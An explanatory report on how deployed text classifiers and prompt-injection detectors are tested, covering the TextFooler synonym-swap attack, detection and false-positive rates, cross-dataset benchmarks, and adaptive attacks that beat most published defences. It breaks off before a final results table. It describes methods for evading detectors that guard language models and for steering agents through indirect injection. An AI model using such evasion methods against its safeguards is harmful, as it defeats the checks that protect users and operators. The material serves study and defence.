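# How deployed text classifiers are tested against adversarial inputs, and who does the testing

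## Text classifiers in use, how they are attacked, and how failure is measured

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam". *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) mentions classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative and news stories as business or technology. When an organisation puts a classifier into use, its labels can determine whether a message goes to a junk folder, a job application proceeds, or a chatbot answers. A few of the people who want a different label will reword their text until they get it. Adversarial testing is the attempt to find those rewordings before they do.

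### From text to label

The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into numbers. The model uses these numbers to compute a score for each label, usually between 0 and 1. The software compares the score with a threshold, the value above which it flags the input. If a spam filter gives a message a score of 0.93 for "spam", the message goes to the junk folder when the threshold is 0.90 but reaches the inbox when the threshold is 0.95.

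Whoever runs the classifier chooses the threshold, so two organisations can get very different results from the same model. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Operators also can't read the score as a probability. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) cites earlier findings that modern neural networks are systematically overconfident. A model with badly calibrated scores may rank attacks above harmless text on average and still leave many attacks below a cautious threshold.

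Three kinds of deployed classifier appear throughout this report. A spam filter labels incoming email. A CV screener labels job applications, for instance as "shortlist" or "do not shortlist". A detector checks inputs before they reach a large language model (a model that generates text in reply to instructions) and flags those meant to subvert it; some detectors also check the model's output for harmful content. Akinrele and Gowda describe the detector's task as deciding whether to allow or block each prompt, with a limit on how many legitimate prompts it may block.

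### Adversarial inputs, prompt injections and jailbreaks

An adversarial input is text that someone has written or altered so that a classifier mislabels it while it still serves its author's purpose. A spammer could get a weather report past any filter, but it wouldn't count as adversarial because it wouldn't sell anything. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces demonstrations against simple spam filters to 2004.

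Prompt injections and jailbreaks are attacks on language models. A prompt injection is text that makes the model follow instructions its operator did not intend. It works because the model receives the operator's instructions and outside text together, with no firm boundary between them. An indirect injection arrives in a document, email or web page that the model reads for a user, who is often the victim. A jailbreak is a prompt, normally written by the user, that is meant to make the model produce what its safety rules forbid.

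Neither of these has to deceive a classifier unless one is present. When a detector guards the model, an attack must get the detector to label the text harmless and still get the model to act on it. These requirements can conflict, since a disguise heavy enough to hide a request from the detector may also hide it from the model. But the same input can also meet both. Vassilev and colleagues warn that detectors built on language models can also be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

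The distinction is less clear when the classifier is itself a language model that receives its task as an instruction, such as "decide whether this applicant meets the criteria". An instruction hidden in a CV would then be both an indirect prompt injection and an adversarial input. Ordinary rewording can also mislead such classifiers. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports that natural-looking rewrites misled GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on four classification tasks, and that the rewrites also misled models not used to produce them.

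### The word-substitution attack

Academic research on attacking text classifiers developed around one procedure. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced its best-known version, TextFooler. The program sends text to the classifier and reads the scores it returns, so it needs no knowledge of the model's internals.

Take the film-review sentence "Perfect performance by the actor", which a sentiment classifier labels positive. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and records how far the score for the correct label falls. In symbols, the importance of a word *w* in a text *X* with correct label *Y* is

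I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w),

where F_Y is the classifier's score for *Y*. If the deletion changes the label altogether, the formula adds the rise in the score of the new label. Suppose the sentence scores 0.99 for "positive", 0.70 without "perfect" and 0.98 without "actor". "Perfect" then has an importance of 0.29 and "actor" of 0.01, so the program starts with "perfect". It skips function words such as "the", because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar.

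The program then collects up to 50 near-synonyms for the chosen word, keeps those that are the same part of speech, and puts each into the sentence. A second model compares each new sentence with the original and rejects those whose meaning differs too much. If any remaining candidate changes the label, the program picks the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the substitute that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word. In *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), replacing "perfect" with "spotless" in this sentence changed the classifier's output from 99% positive to 100% negative.

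Jin and colleagues trained their own target models on public datasets and attacked each with 1,000 test texts. On one-sentence film reviews, the accuracy of BERT, then among the strongest models for classifying text, fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. The program changed about 17% of the words and sent the classifier about 166 queries per review. Much of the drop in accuracy depended on the ranking step. When the researchers replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

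The result is weakest at the third step of the procedure, the check on meaning. Jin and colleagues had human judges label the original and altered versions of 100 film reviews, which had been altered to attack an older kind of model. The labels for the two versions agreed in 92% of cases, and the judges rated the pairs as highly similar. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) objected that people may call two sentences "similar" merely because most of the words match. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's output averaged 3.28, below their proposed minimum of 4. In one review, the program had changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "ride" to "motorbike", so a classifier that changed its verdict on that sentence arguably made no mistake.

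They then tightened the similarity thresholds until judges on average agreed that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar checker. The share of film reviews on which the attack succeeded fell from 86.6% to 10.6%, so most of TextFooler's apparent success on this test had come from lenient checking. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found the problem in four widely used methods, which produce a large fraction of substitutes that are ungrammatical or change the meaning.

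Classifiers may still be vulnerable to rewording, because the stricter test limits the attacker to near-synonyms and good grammar, and spammers do not have to follow those limits. They only need to preserve the offer and the way to reply to it. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about people who share illegal PDF files, whose readers know that someone has altered the document and do not mind. A test of a deployed classifier must therefore base its rules on what the attacker needs the text to accomplish. For a CV screener, the altered application must still seem credible to a recruiter, and for a detector, the language model must still act on the altered prompt.

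TextAttack, the other major work of this period, is a toolkit that put 16 published attacks into one program. It describes every attack by four parts: a goal (such as any wrong label), constraints (such as grammar or similarity of meaning), a transformation (such as swapping words) and a search method that decides what to try next. This let researchers see which part of an attack was responsible for its results. Morris and colleagues used the toolkit to compare TextFooler with an older attack under the same constraints. They found that the older attack's search method was more successful but needed over 40 times as many queries.

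Researchers also tried to make classifiers more robust by training them on the altered texts, with mixed results. Jin and colleagues retrained BERT this way and raised its accuracy under attack on film reviews from 11.5% to 18.7%. The re-evaluation found no significant gain from similar training. In the TextAttack experiments, training that kept generating new attacks raised a smaller sentiment classifier's accuracy under TextFooler from 2.23% to 29.63%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered text from 77.30% to 61.85%.

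Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, observed that many successful adversarial examples from existing methods differ from the original by a single word. Xu's 2023 MIT dissertation, *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*, uses that observation to build an attack that needs fewer queries than earlier ones. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) still cites the earlier tool TextAttack, and says a test must check meaning, fluency and the validity of each change as well as the label. None of the experiments above was run on a live product. MIT CSAIL's *Hey Alexa*, an article about TextFooler, links the method to spam filtering and hate-speech flagging, but the classifiers that Jin and colleagues attacked sorted news, fake news and reviews.

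### What a tester has to work with

The result of a test depends heavily on how much the tester knows about the system. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. In practice, this means having the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In a black-box attack, the attacker can submit inputs and see results but knows little or nothing else. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the design but lacks the weights.

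Some black-box services return scores, so a tester can see that a change moved the text from 0.97 to 0.91 and build on it. Others return only the label, so a near miss looks the same as a complete failure. TextFooler needs scores to rank words in the way described above. Attacks that use only labels search along the boundary between two labels, and much of the research on them is about reducing the number of queries.

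An attacker's access also depends on how many queries they can send. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Against BERT, TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries on film reviews of about 20 words and 4,403 on news articles of about 885 words. Whether an attacker can send that many depends on the product. A person with a chatbot account may be able to send hundreds of prompts in an evening, while a job applicant usually submits one CV and learns the outcome weeks later, if at all. Operators can make attacks harder by capping the number of queries or withholding the classifier's scores, but both measures can also get in the way of legitimate use.

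An attacker with limited access to a classifier may practise on another model, usually by training a substitute, attacking it with full knowledge of how it works, and sending the successful texts to the real target. Vassilev and colleagues list a case in which researchers used a substitute to help them evade the email protection of the security company Proofpoint. The method is unreliable. When Jin and colleagues took long film reviews that had fooled one of their models and gave them to another, the second model misjudged only about 10% to 25% of them. But the practice uses up no attempts against the real system, and the operator can't see it.

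Giving testers the weights, which outsiders will never have, lets them learn how the classifier fares against the worst case, including an attacker who knows every defence in place. Real attackers often need much less. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing detector that judged web pages by their images. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial ones, made with simple tricks such as cropping and blurring. A tester who tries only sophisticated searches could miss such tricks.

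### Detection rate, false-positive rate and the rarity of attacks

Two measures describe how well a classifier separates attacks from harmless inputs. The detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. To work out how likely a flagged input is to be an attack, an operator needs both rates and also has to know how common attacks are.

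A hypothetical detector receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its detection rate is 95% and its false-positive rate is 1%.

| | Inputs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 | 989,060 |

Of the 10,940 flagged inputs, 950 are attacks, or about 9%. If the operator blocks every flagged input, it turns away about ten harmless ones for each attack it stops. If people instead spend a minute reviewing each flagged input, the reviews take about 180 hours a day.

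The same detector would look excellent on a test set split evenly between attacks and harmless text, where about 99% of its flags would be right. Overall accuracy misleads in the other direction, making the detector look worse than a program that never flags anything. The detector in the table labels 99.0% of inputs correctly, while that program would label 99.9% correctly. Lowering the false-positive rate makes a larger share of flags correct. With detection unchanged, about half the flags are right at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and about nine in ten at 0.01%. Akinrele and Gowda note that harmless prompts often dominate real traffic, so even a modest false-positive rate can make a safeguard unusable. They recommend measuring detection at a fixed, low false-positive rate. A detection rate published without its false-positive rate has little meaning, because any classifier can detect 100%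 of attacks by flagging everything.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their goal, but studies differ in what they count as an attack and as a goal. Morris and colleagues count the share of inputs for which the attack program finds at least one altered version that fools the model and satisfies the constraints. Jin and colleagues divide the number of wrong predictions by the number of adversarial examples. They also report accuracy after the attack, which includes texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The success rate can be calculated from the accuracy before and after the attack. A fall from 86.0% to 11.5% means that the attack overturned 74.5 of every 86 correct answers, or 86.6%, which is the success rate that Morris and colleagues give for TextFooler on film reviews.

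For a CV screener, the more natural measure is usually how often rewording an application changes the decision. None of the screener's labels means "attack", so there is no detection rate to compute.

An attack on a language model guarded by a detector should count as successful only if the text passes the detector and the model then does what the attacker wanted. Suppose the detector misses 10% of a set of attacks and the model would follow 20% of them without the detector. If the two failures are unrelated, 2% of the attacks succeed. If the model follows every attack the detector misses, 10% succeed, and if it follows none of those, none succeed. Testers cannot determine the success rate by testing the detector and the model separately, so they have to test the combined system.

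### Repeated attempts

All these rates describe a single attempt, but an attacker who fails can usually try again, so even a 95% detection rate can offer little protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 51% for 14 attempts and 92% for 50.

Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Resending the same text to a classifier that always gives it the same score gains nothing, and small variations on a failed text tend to fail for the same reason. The average may also hide differences between attackers. If 5% of attackers have a text that always passes and the rest have texts that never do, the share who succeed is 5% on the first attempt and still 5% on the fourteenth. Operators can also limit the number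 of attempts by banning accounts that keep trying.

However, attackers also learn from earlier attempts, which has the opposite effect. TextFooler chose each of its 166 queries per review using the classifier's earlier answers, and it succeeded far more often than it failed. A static test, in which the attacks are fixed beforehand, cannot measure such an attacker's chance of success. An adaptive test, in which the attacker changes the inputs in response to what the classifier does, comes closer. The calculation that assumes independent attempts is best treated as a warning about how fast small chances accumulate, not as a forecast.

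### Why testing continues after release, and who can test

A test result applies to one version of a system on one date. New attacks appear, and the vendor may retrain the classifier. The operator may also replace the language model behind it, and an attack that failed on the old model may work on the new one. Akinrele and Gowda caution that a detector evaluated only on conversational prompts can receive considerably different text when an operator connects it to retrieved documents or software tools. Ordinary inputs also change over time, a process known as drift, so measured performance goes out of date even without an attacker. For reasons like these, Vassilev and colleagues favour continuous evaluation after deployment.

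Several parties could test a deployed classifier, and their access differs. The vendor supplies the classifier or the service that contains it. It normally holds the weights and training data, so it can run white-box tests before anyone else sees the product. A platform, such as a cloud provider, hosts the classifier and offers it to others, and may see attack patterns across many users. An application developer builds a product around the classifier and decides what happens after a flag, so it is well placed to test the whole product. The customer uses the classifier in its own product or work. It has the harmless text from its own business that is needed to measure the false-positive rate it will experience, but it may see only the classifier's labels. One organisation can fill several of these roles. For example, a developer who calls a vendor's detector from an app is also that vendor's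 customer.

Independent researchers test classifiers from outside, using published weights or an ordinary user's access. Some take part in red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system with its owner's permission, or in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Public bodies can run tests, write guidance or require testing by law. Staff of NIST and of the US and UK government institutes for AI safety and security helped write the taxonomy used here, along with authors from a university and a company. In that taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues list expert red teaming, bug bounties and monitoring by deployers among the ways to find and handle weaknesses, but NIST's guidance is voluntary.

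## Benchmark tests of prompt-attack detectors: the leave-one-dataset-out study

A benchmark for prompt-attack detectors is a fixed set of attacks and harmless prompts, labelled so that people can compare detectors. Many detectors score close to perfect on these sets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) argues that these scores overstate how well a detector will handle prompts from sources it was not trained on. Max Fomin works at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. He trained his own classifier, tested several published detectors alongside it, and released the code.

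### How the benchmark is built

Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a benchmark of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. He counted requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injections, and attempts to extract hidden information such as a secret password as malicious. The harmless prompts include everyday instructions and emails from the Enron corpus. To keep the computation manageable, he took at most 10,000 prompts from most sources.

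A prompt's source dataset often determines its label. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts. Each dataset also has its own layout. In LLMail, which comes from a Microsoft contest, every attack is an email with a subject line and a body. Every prompt in Mosscap, from the security company Lakera, comes after the same opening text about a password. In BIPIA, another Microsoft dataset, the attacker's instruction is at the end of an email, a table or a piece of code.

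A classifier that recognises which dataset a prompt came from can therefore often give the right label without having learned anything about attacks. To check how easy the datasets are to tell apart, Fomin trained a separate classifier to name each prompt's dataset. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

### Why a random split misleads

The usual test is five-fold cross-validation. Researchers shuffle all the prompts, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. In each round, none of the test prompts were used in training, but they come from the same sources as the training prompts.

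For example, a hypothetical company has three datasets of 1,000 prompts each. The first contains harmless help-desk questions, each a single sentence. The second contains attacks from an email contest, which all begin with "Subject:". The third contains harmless office emails, which also begin with "Subject:" but end with a confidentiality notice. A detector trained on a random mixture of the three can learn to flag any text that has a subject line but no notice, and it will label every test prompt correctly.

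The company then trains the detector again without the office emails. Neither version would catch an attack typed into a chat window, but the new one also flags all 1,000 office emails as attacks, because a subject line was enough to separate attacks from harmless text in its training data. Accuracy on the office emails drops from 100% to 0%.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

For leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin set one dataset aside, trained a classifier from scratch on all the others, and tested it on the one he had set aside. He repeated this for each dataset. Two of the 18 datasets use the same text about a password, and leaving out only one would have kept a near copy in training, so he merged them and ran 17 rounds. Researchers in other fields already used this procedure. Fomin's contribution was to apply it to datasets of prompt attacks and measure the difference it made.

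Fomin's classifier was a linear probe, which reads a language model's internal state instead of the text. As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Fomin took the 4,096 activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Only someone who runs the model with access to its internals can use such a probe.

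He reported the main result as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996, and leave-one-dataset-out testing gave 0.912. The classifier therefore ranked about 1 pair in 250 wrongly under the first test and about 1 in 11 under the second. For three other language models, the gap between the two tests was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

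Six of the datasets have official test sets, which let Fomin compare accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar sources directly.

| Dataset | Accuracy when other prompts from it were in training | Accuracy when the whole dataset was left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
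| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little. Every prompt in the Enron row is harmless, so every flag there is a false positive. The false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, and a company that trusted the first figure would have found about one ordinary email in six flagged.

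Fomin repeated the comparison on five datasets that contain a real mixture of attacks and harmless prompts, because datasets with a single label could make the random split unrealistically easy. The gap in accuracy still averaged 12.5 points.

The AUC figure has a different weakness. A dataset made up entirely of attacks has no harmless prompts to rank them against, so Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 rounds, each of which used a differently trained classifier. If one classifier tends to score high and another low, the pooled AUC falls even when each ranks its own test prompts well. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so part of the 8.4-point gap may reflect differences in the classifiers' scoring scales. Those differences would still be a serious problem for an operator who must set one threshold for all traffic.

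### Results by type of attack

Fomin also tested two detectors that Meta publishes, PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard. As a language-model judge, he used Llama-3.1-8B, instructing it to label each prompt safe or unsafe. The table gives detection rates. The probe was always tested on datasets left out of its training. "Tool-based injections" are those that arrive in the output of a software tool that an agent has called.

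| | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard | Judge | Probe, threshold 0.5 | Probe, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 69.7% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 71.2% | 59.5% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| Tool-based injections | not tested | not tested | 21.5% | 99.2% | 91.5% |
| Extraction attempts | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 79.2% | 68.7% |
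| False-positive rate | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 3.7% |

In the workshop abstract of *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin concluded that PromptGuard 2, LlamaGuard and the judge all fail on indirect attacks against agents. The detection rates of 7% to 37% support that conclusion, but the products had different purposes. Meta trained LlamaGuard to recognise harmful conversation, where it beat everything else, so nobody should expect it to find an instruction hidden in a spreadsheet. The Meta detectors have empty cells for the tool-based test because Fomin left them out, not because they failed. They have no input format for tool descriptions, though he gave the judge those descriptions as ordinary text.

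The false-positive rates in the bottom row also differ by a factor of 17, which makes the columns hard to compare. Fomin therefore adjusted the probe's threshold to match each competing detector's false-positive rate. At LlamaGuard's 3.0%, the probe detected 60.4% of indirect injections, against 27.4% for LlamaGuard. At PromptGuard 2's 0.4%, the probe detected only 20.5%, against 37.3% for PromptGuard 2, which also did better on jailbreaks and extraction attempts. Fomin claims in the introduction to the later version that the probe beats PromptGuard 2 on indirect attacks at matched rates, but his own results show the opposite.

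Averages by attack type also hide large differences between datasets. The probe detected 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Detection also depended on the underlying language model. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the tool-based injections, while one on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. When Fomin left all harmful requests out of training, to imitate a kind of attack the classifier had never seen, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

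The judge's results depended heavily on its instructions. On a smaller set of indirect injections and harmless prompts, the judge detected 11.0% of attacks with Fomin's original wording, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. Adding three worked examples raised detection to 46.0% and false positives to 3.5%. Telling the model to act as a security analyst raised detection to 93.0%, but the judge then flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts overall and 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. A benchmark that tests only one instruction could therefore report almost any result in this range as the performance of "a language-model judge".

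Two smaller detectors made opposite errors. Protect AI's detector flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught just 8.0% of indirect injections. Deepset's caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

### What the classifier had learned

To find out what the probe relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Ideally each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea, such as role-play or text in a foreign language. He trained a classifier on these features and measured how much each feature's weight changed when a dataset was left out. For feature *j*, the retention is

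r_j = min over *i* of (w_j without dataset *i* / w_j with all datasets),

where w_j is the feature's weight. If a feature has a weight of 4.0 in the full classifier but only 0.4 once the emails are gone, its retention is 0.1, and most of its apparent value came from the emails. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5.

By this measure, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts. On the larger Gemma-3-27B, the share was 44%. These results depend on the chosen cutoff of 0.5. The 28% falls to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

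Fomin's next experiment gave evidence that the shortcuts do not cause the poor results on new datasets. When he removed all 14, average AUC on the mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. He then tried to erase from the activations the 16 directions that best identified a prompt's source. Overall accuracy fell by 1.75 points, whereas erasing random directions made almost no difference. Detection of the LLMail attacks rose by 21.4 points, but detection of the tool-based injections fell by 34.4. Some of the information that identifies a prompt's source therefore seems to help in recognising attacks too, so a developer can't simply delete it. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

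### Harmless prompts that look suspicious

A detector that reacts to single words may flag a programmer who asks whether to ignore a warning. A benchmark whose harmless half consists of recipes and homework questions won't reveal this flaw. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set called NotInject to find such detectors. They ranked words by their frequency in attacks and in harmless prompts, and picked those that ranked much higher in attacks, such as "ignore". A language model and three people with security expertise removed words that had no clear connection to attacks. The language model then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words, and people checked the results. The set has 339 prompts, 113 for each number of words.

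Meta's first PromptGuard wrongly flagged 336 of the 339 harmless prompts, an accuracy of 0.88%. Protect AI's detector labelled 56.6% correctly and Lakera's commercial one 87.6%. Because every prompt is harmless, a program that never flags anything would score 100%, although Li and Liu treat 50% as the level of random guessing. LlamaGuard scored 99.7%, but it detected only 28.3% of the attacks in a companion test.

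Li and Liu also built their own detector, which scored 87.3% on NotInject and detected 77.4% of attacks. They trained it partly on harmless sentences that the language model used for NotInject had written around one, two or three suspicious words. They took those words from their detector's mistakes, not from NotInject, but making training and test sentences the same way can still inflate a detector's score. Leaving the test set out of training doesn't prevent this, and Fomin warns that his own method will underestimate the problem when datasets were made in similar ways.

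Some later products do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the prompts with one or two suspicious words and 2.65% of those with three. IBM's Granite model flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. There is still a trade-off between avoiding false alarms and detecting attacks. In *CourtGuard* (2025), one language model used as a judge caught 95.7% of the LLMail attacks but got only 58.5% of NotInject right, while a smaller one got 99.1% of NotInject right and caught 17.4% of the attacks.

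### Detection at a tolerable false-positive rate

*PromptShield* (2025) tested detectors at low false-positive rates, as Akinrele and Gowda recommend. At its default threshold, the first version of PromptGuard detected 22.8% of attacks in these tests and blocked about 3% of harmless prompts. According to the paper, it is doubtful that any provider would accept blocking that much legitimate use.

*From Detection to Decision* (2026) reports the most recent figures, which are lower still. At a false-positive rate of 1%, every method, including two versions of PromptGuard and a language-model judge, detected between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks. These figures don't predict performance on live traffic, because attacks made up 88.2% of the test set and some of the harmless prompts came from NotInject, which Li and Liu wrote to provoke false alarms. Still, the result rules out letting any of these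 detectors block prompts unsupervised on that mixture, even though some had respectable AUC scores.

The type of document affects a detector's results as much as the choice of metric does. PromptGuard 2 wrongly flagged 0.4% of Fomin's harmless prompts. In *LongPIBench* (2026), which uses long synthetic documents, it flagged 41% of harmless inputs in a CV-screening task and 95% in an email-summary task. It caught every attack in those two tasks, but a recruiter could hardly use it with so many false alarms. This variation between document types is the main reason for a customer to keep a test set of its own documents.

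### HateCheck and the end of Perspective

Hate speech classifiers had already shown similar problems. They did well on test data from familiar sources and poorly elsewhere, and an overall score did not show where they failed. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) adapted a method from software testing, in which engineers check one function of a program at a time. They interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, reviewed earlier research, and wrote 29 small tests, each covering a single ability, with 3,728 cases in all. One test contains direct threats, another contains hateful remarks with altered spelling, and 11 contain harmless text that resembles hate, such as a message that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. Five people checked every label.

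Röttger and colleagues tested four classifiers, including Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates comments for qualities such as toxicity and attacks on identity. The researchers sent the cases through the public interface in December 2020 and counted an identity-attack score above 50% as "hateful". Perspective got 89.5% of the hateful cases right but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It recognised every threat and, depending on the test, between 68% and 89% of the cases with altered spelling. It correctly labelled only 3.8% of the sentences that denied a hateful statement, along the lines of "no member of this group deserves to die". No one could have identified this problem with negation from the overall accuracy of 76.6%. The researchers cautioned that passing a test shows little more than that a classifier lacks one particular weakness.

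*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended HateCheck's method to ten languages, and *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) used the extended version to test ChatGPT. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, cites HateCheck as a prominent predecessor. Other researchers included HateCheck's cases in a larger benchmark, HateModerate, and *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) relied on results from that benchmark when choosing OpenAI's moderation tool. NotInject follows much the same logic, using harmless prompts that share vocabulary with attacks.

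According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw attributes the closure to progress in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day.

Researchers had problems with Perspective before its closure. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and criticised Jigsaw for retraining the model without version numbers or a record of changes. They cite an earlier team that rescored one set of prompts with a later version and found 49% fewer labelled toxic. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. Nobody will be able to repeat these measurements after December. Hartmann and colleagues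 have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that some study can continue. HateCheck's cases remain available, and anyone can run them on another classifier.

### Who runs benchmarks, and what they can settle

Most people who build benchmarks have a stake in the results. Fomin's employer sells protection for agents, and his probe did best on attacks against agents. Lakera sells a detector and also supplied two of Fomin's datasets and a benchmark that Li and Liu used. Deepset published both a detector and a dataset. A vendor that supplies the test prompts influences what counts as an attack, and it may have trained its detector on similar examples. Academic teams benefit from finding that existing tools fail, particularly when they propose a new one, as Li and Liu did. Röttger and colleagues offered no competing product, which makes their results easier to trust.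 When the prompts and code are public, as Fomin's are, a rival can at least rerun the test.

Benchmarks work well for comparing detectors on the same prompts at the same false-positive rate. Vendors and customers can also use them as regression checks, rerunning the same prompts after every update to see whether anything has broken. Perspective's users needed such a check each time Jigsaw retrained the model.

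Leave-one-dataset-out testing makes these comparisons better reflect how detectors perform on unfamiliar data, but the estimate depends on the datasets chosen and can be too high or too low if they don't resemble live traffic. Fomin also states that his method measures the effect of a shift in data, not resistance to an attacker who responds, which requires an adaptive test. The LLMail attacks came from a contest in which people adjusted their emails to get past defences. In his benchmark those emails are fixed, so the contestants could not revise them against the detectors he tested.

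## Tests by attackers who adapt: twelve published defences re-examined

An adaptive test lets the attacker revise a failed text, which Fomin's benchmark does not. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

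Nine of the fourteen authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the others came from universities and smaller organisations. Those three companies mainly sell language models, not detectors, although Google makes Model Armor, one of the twelve defences. Nasr and colleagues later published the study at the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

### Why static tests mislead

Developers usually test a defence on published attack prompts that worked against an earlier model. They often train it on similar prompts too, which can inflate its score, as in Fomin's experiments. In most applications of machine learning, a system that had only learned known examples would still be partly useful because many future inputs resemble past ones, but an attacker looks for inputs that are different.

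Some developers also run an attack program against their defence. Nasr and colleagues object that these programs usually have small computing budgets and aren't adapted to the defence being tested. They prefer the standard used in computer security, where a defence counts as robust only if a well-resourced attacker who knows its design can't reliably beat it. Even passing an adaptive test doesn't prove robustness, since a better attacker might still beat the defence.

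### How the attacks adapt

All the attacks repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes texts, scores how close each came to the goal, selects the most promising, and uses them to update the next texts it proposes. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways.

Gradient methods use a model's internals to calculate which changes to the text should help the attack. The researchers consider them unreliable for language models and used them against only one defence. In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes the attacks, and training rewards it for those that score well. The attacking model could read the methods section of the defence's paper. It had 32 sessions of five attempts each for every test item.

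The search uses one language model to rewrite earlier attempts, eight at a time, and another to grade the results from 1 to 10 and comment on them. The program keeps a varied pool of the best texts and draws on it for the next round, up to a limit of 800 queries. In the tests of detectors, the search also received the detector's confidence score and its decision to flag or pass the text.

More than 500 people took part in the fourth version, an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. Each contestant wrote text for an AI agent to encounter during a task, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised the text. The organisers didn't tell contestants that a defence might be present.

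The search and the contest both used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent working with email, calendars, bookings and workplace chat. Each scenario pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal, such as making the agent send an email. The attacker pursues this goal by indirect injection. The search covered 80 pairs.

### Results for the four detectors

PIGuard, Protect AI's detector and Meta's PromptGuard are small models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Li, Liu and two colleagues designed PIGuard to raise fewer false alarms. Google doesn't disclose how Model Armor works. In the table, the fixed attack is a standard AgentDojo template, and the last column gives the share of users' ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

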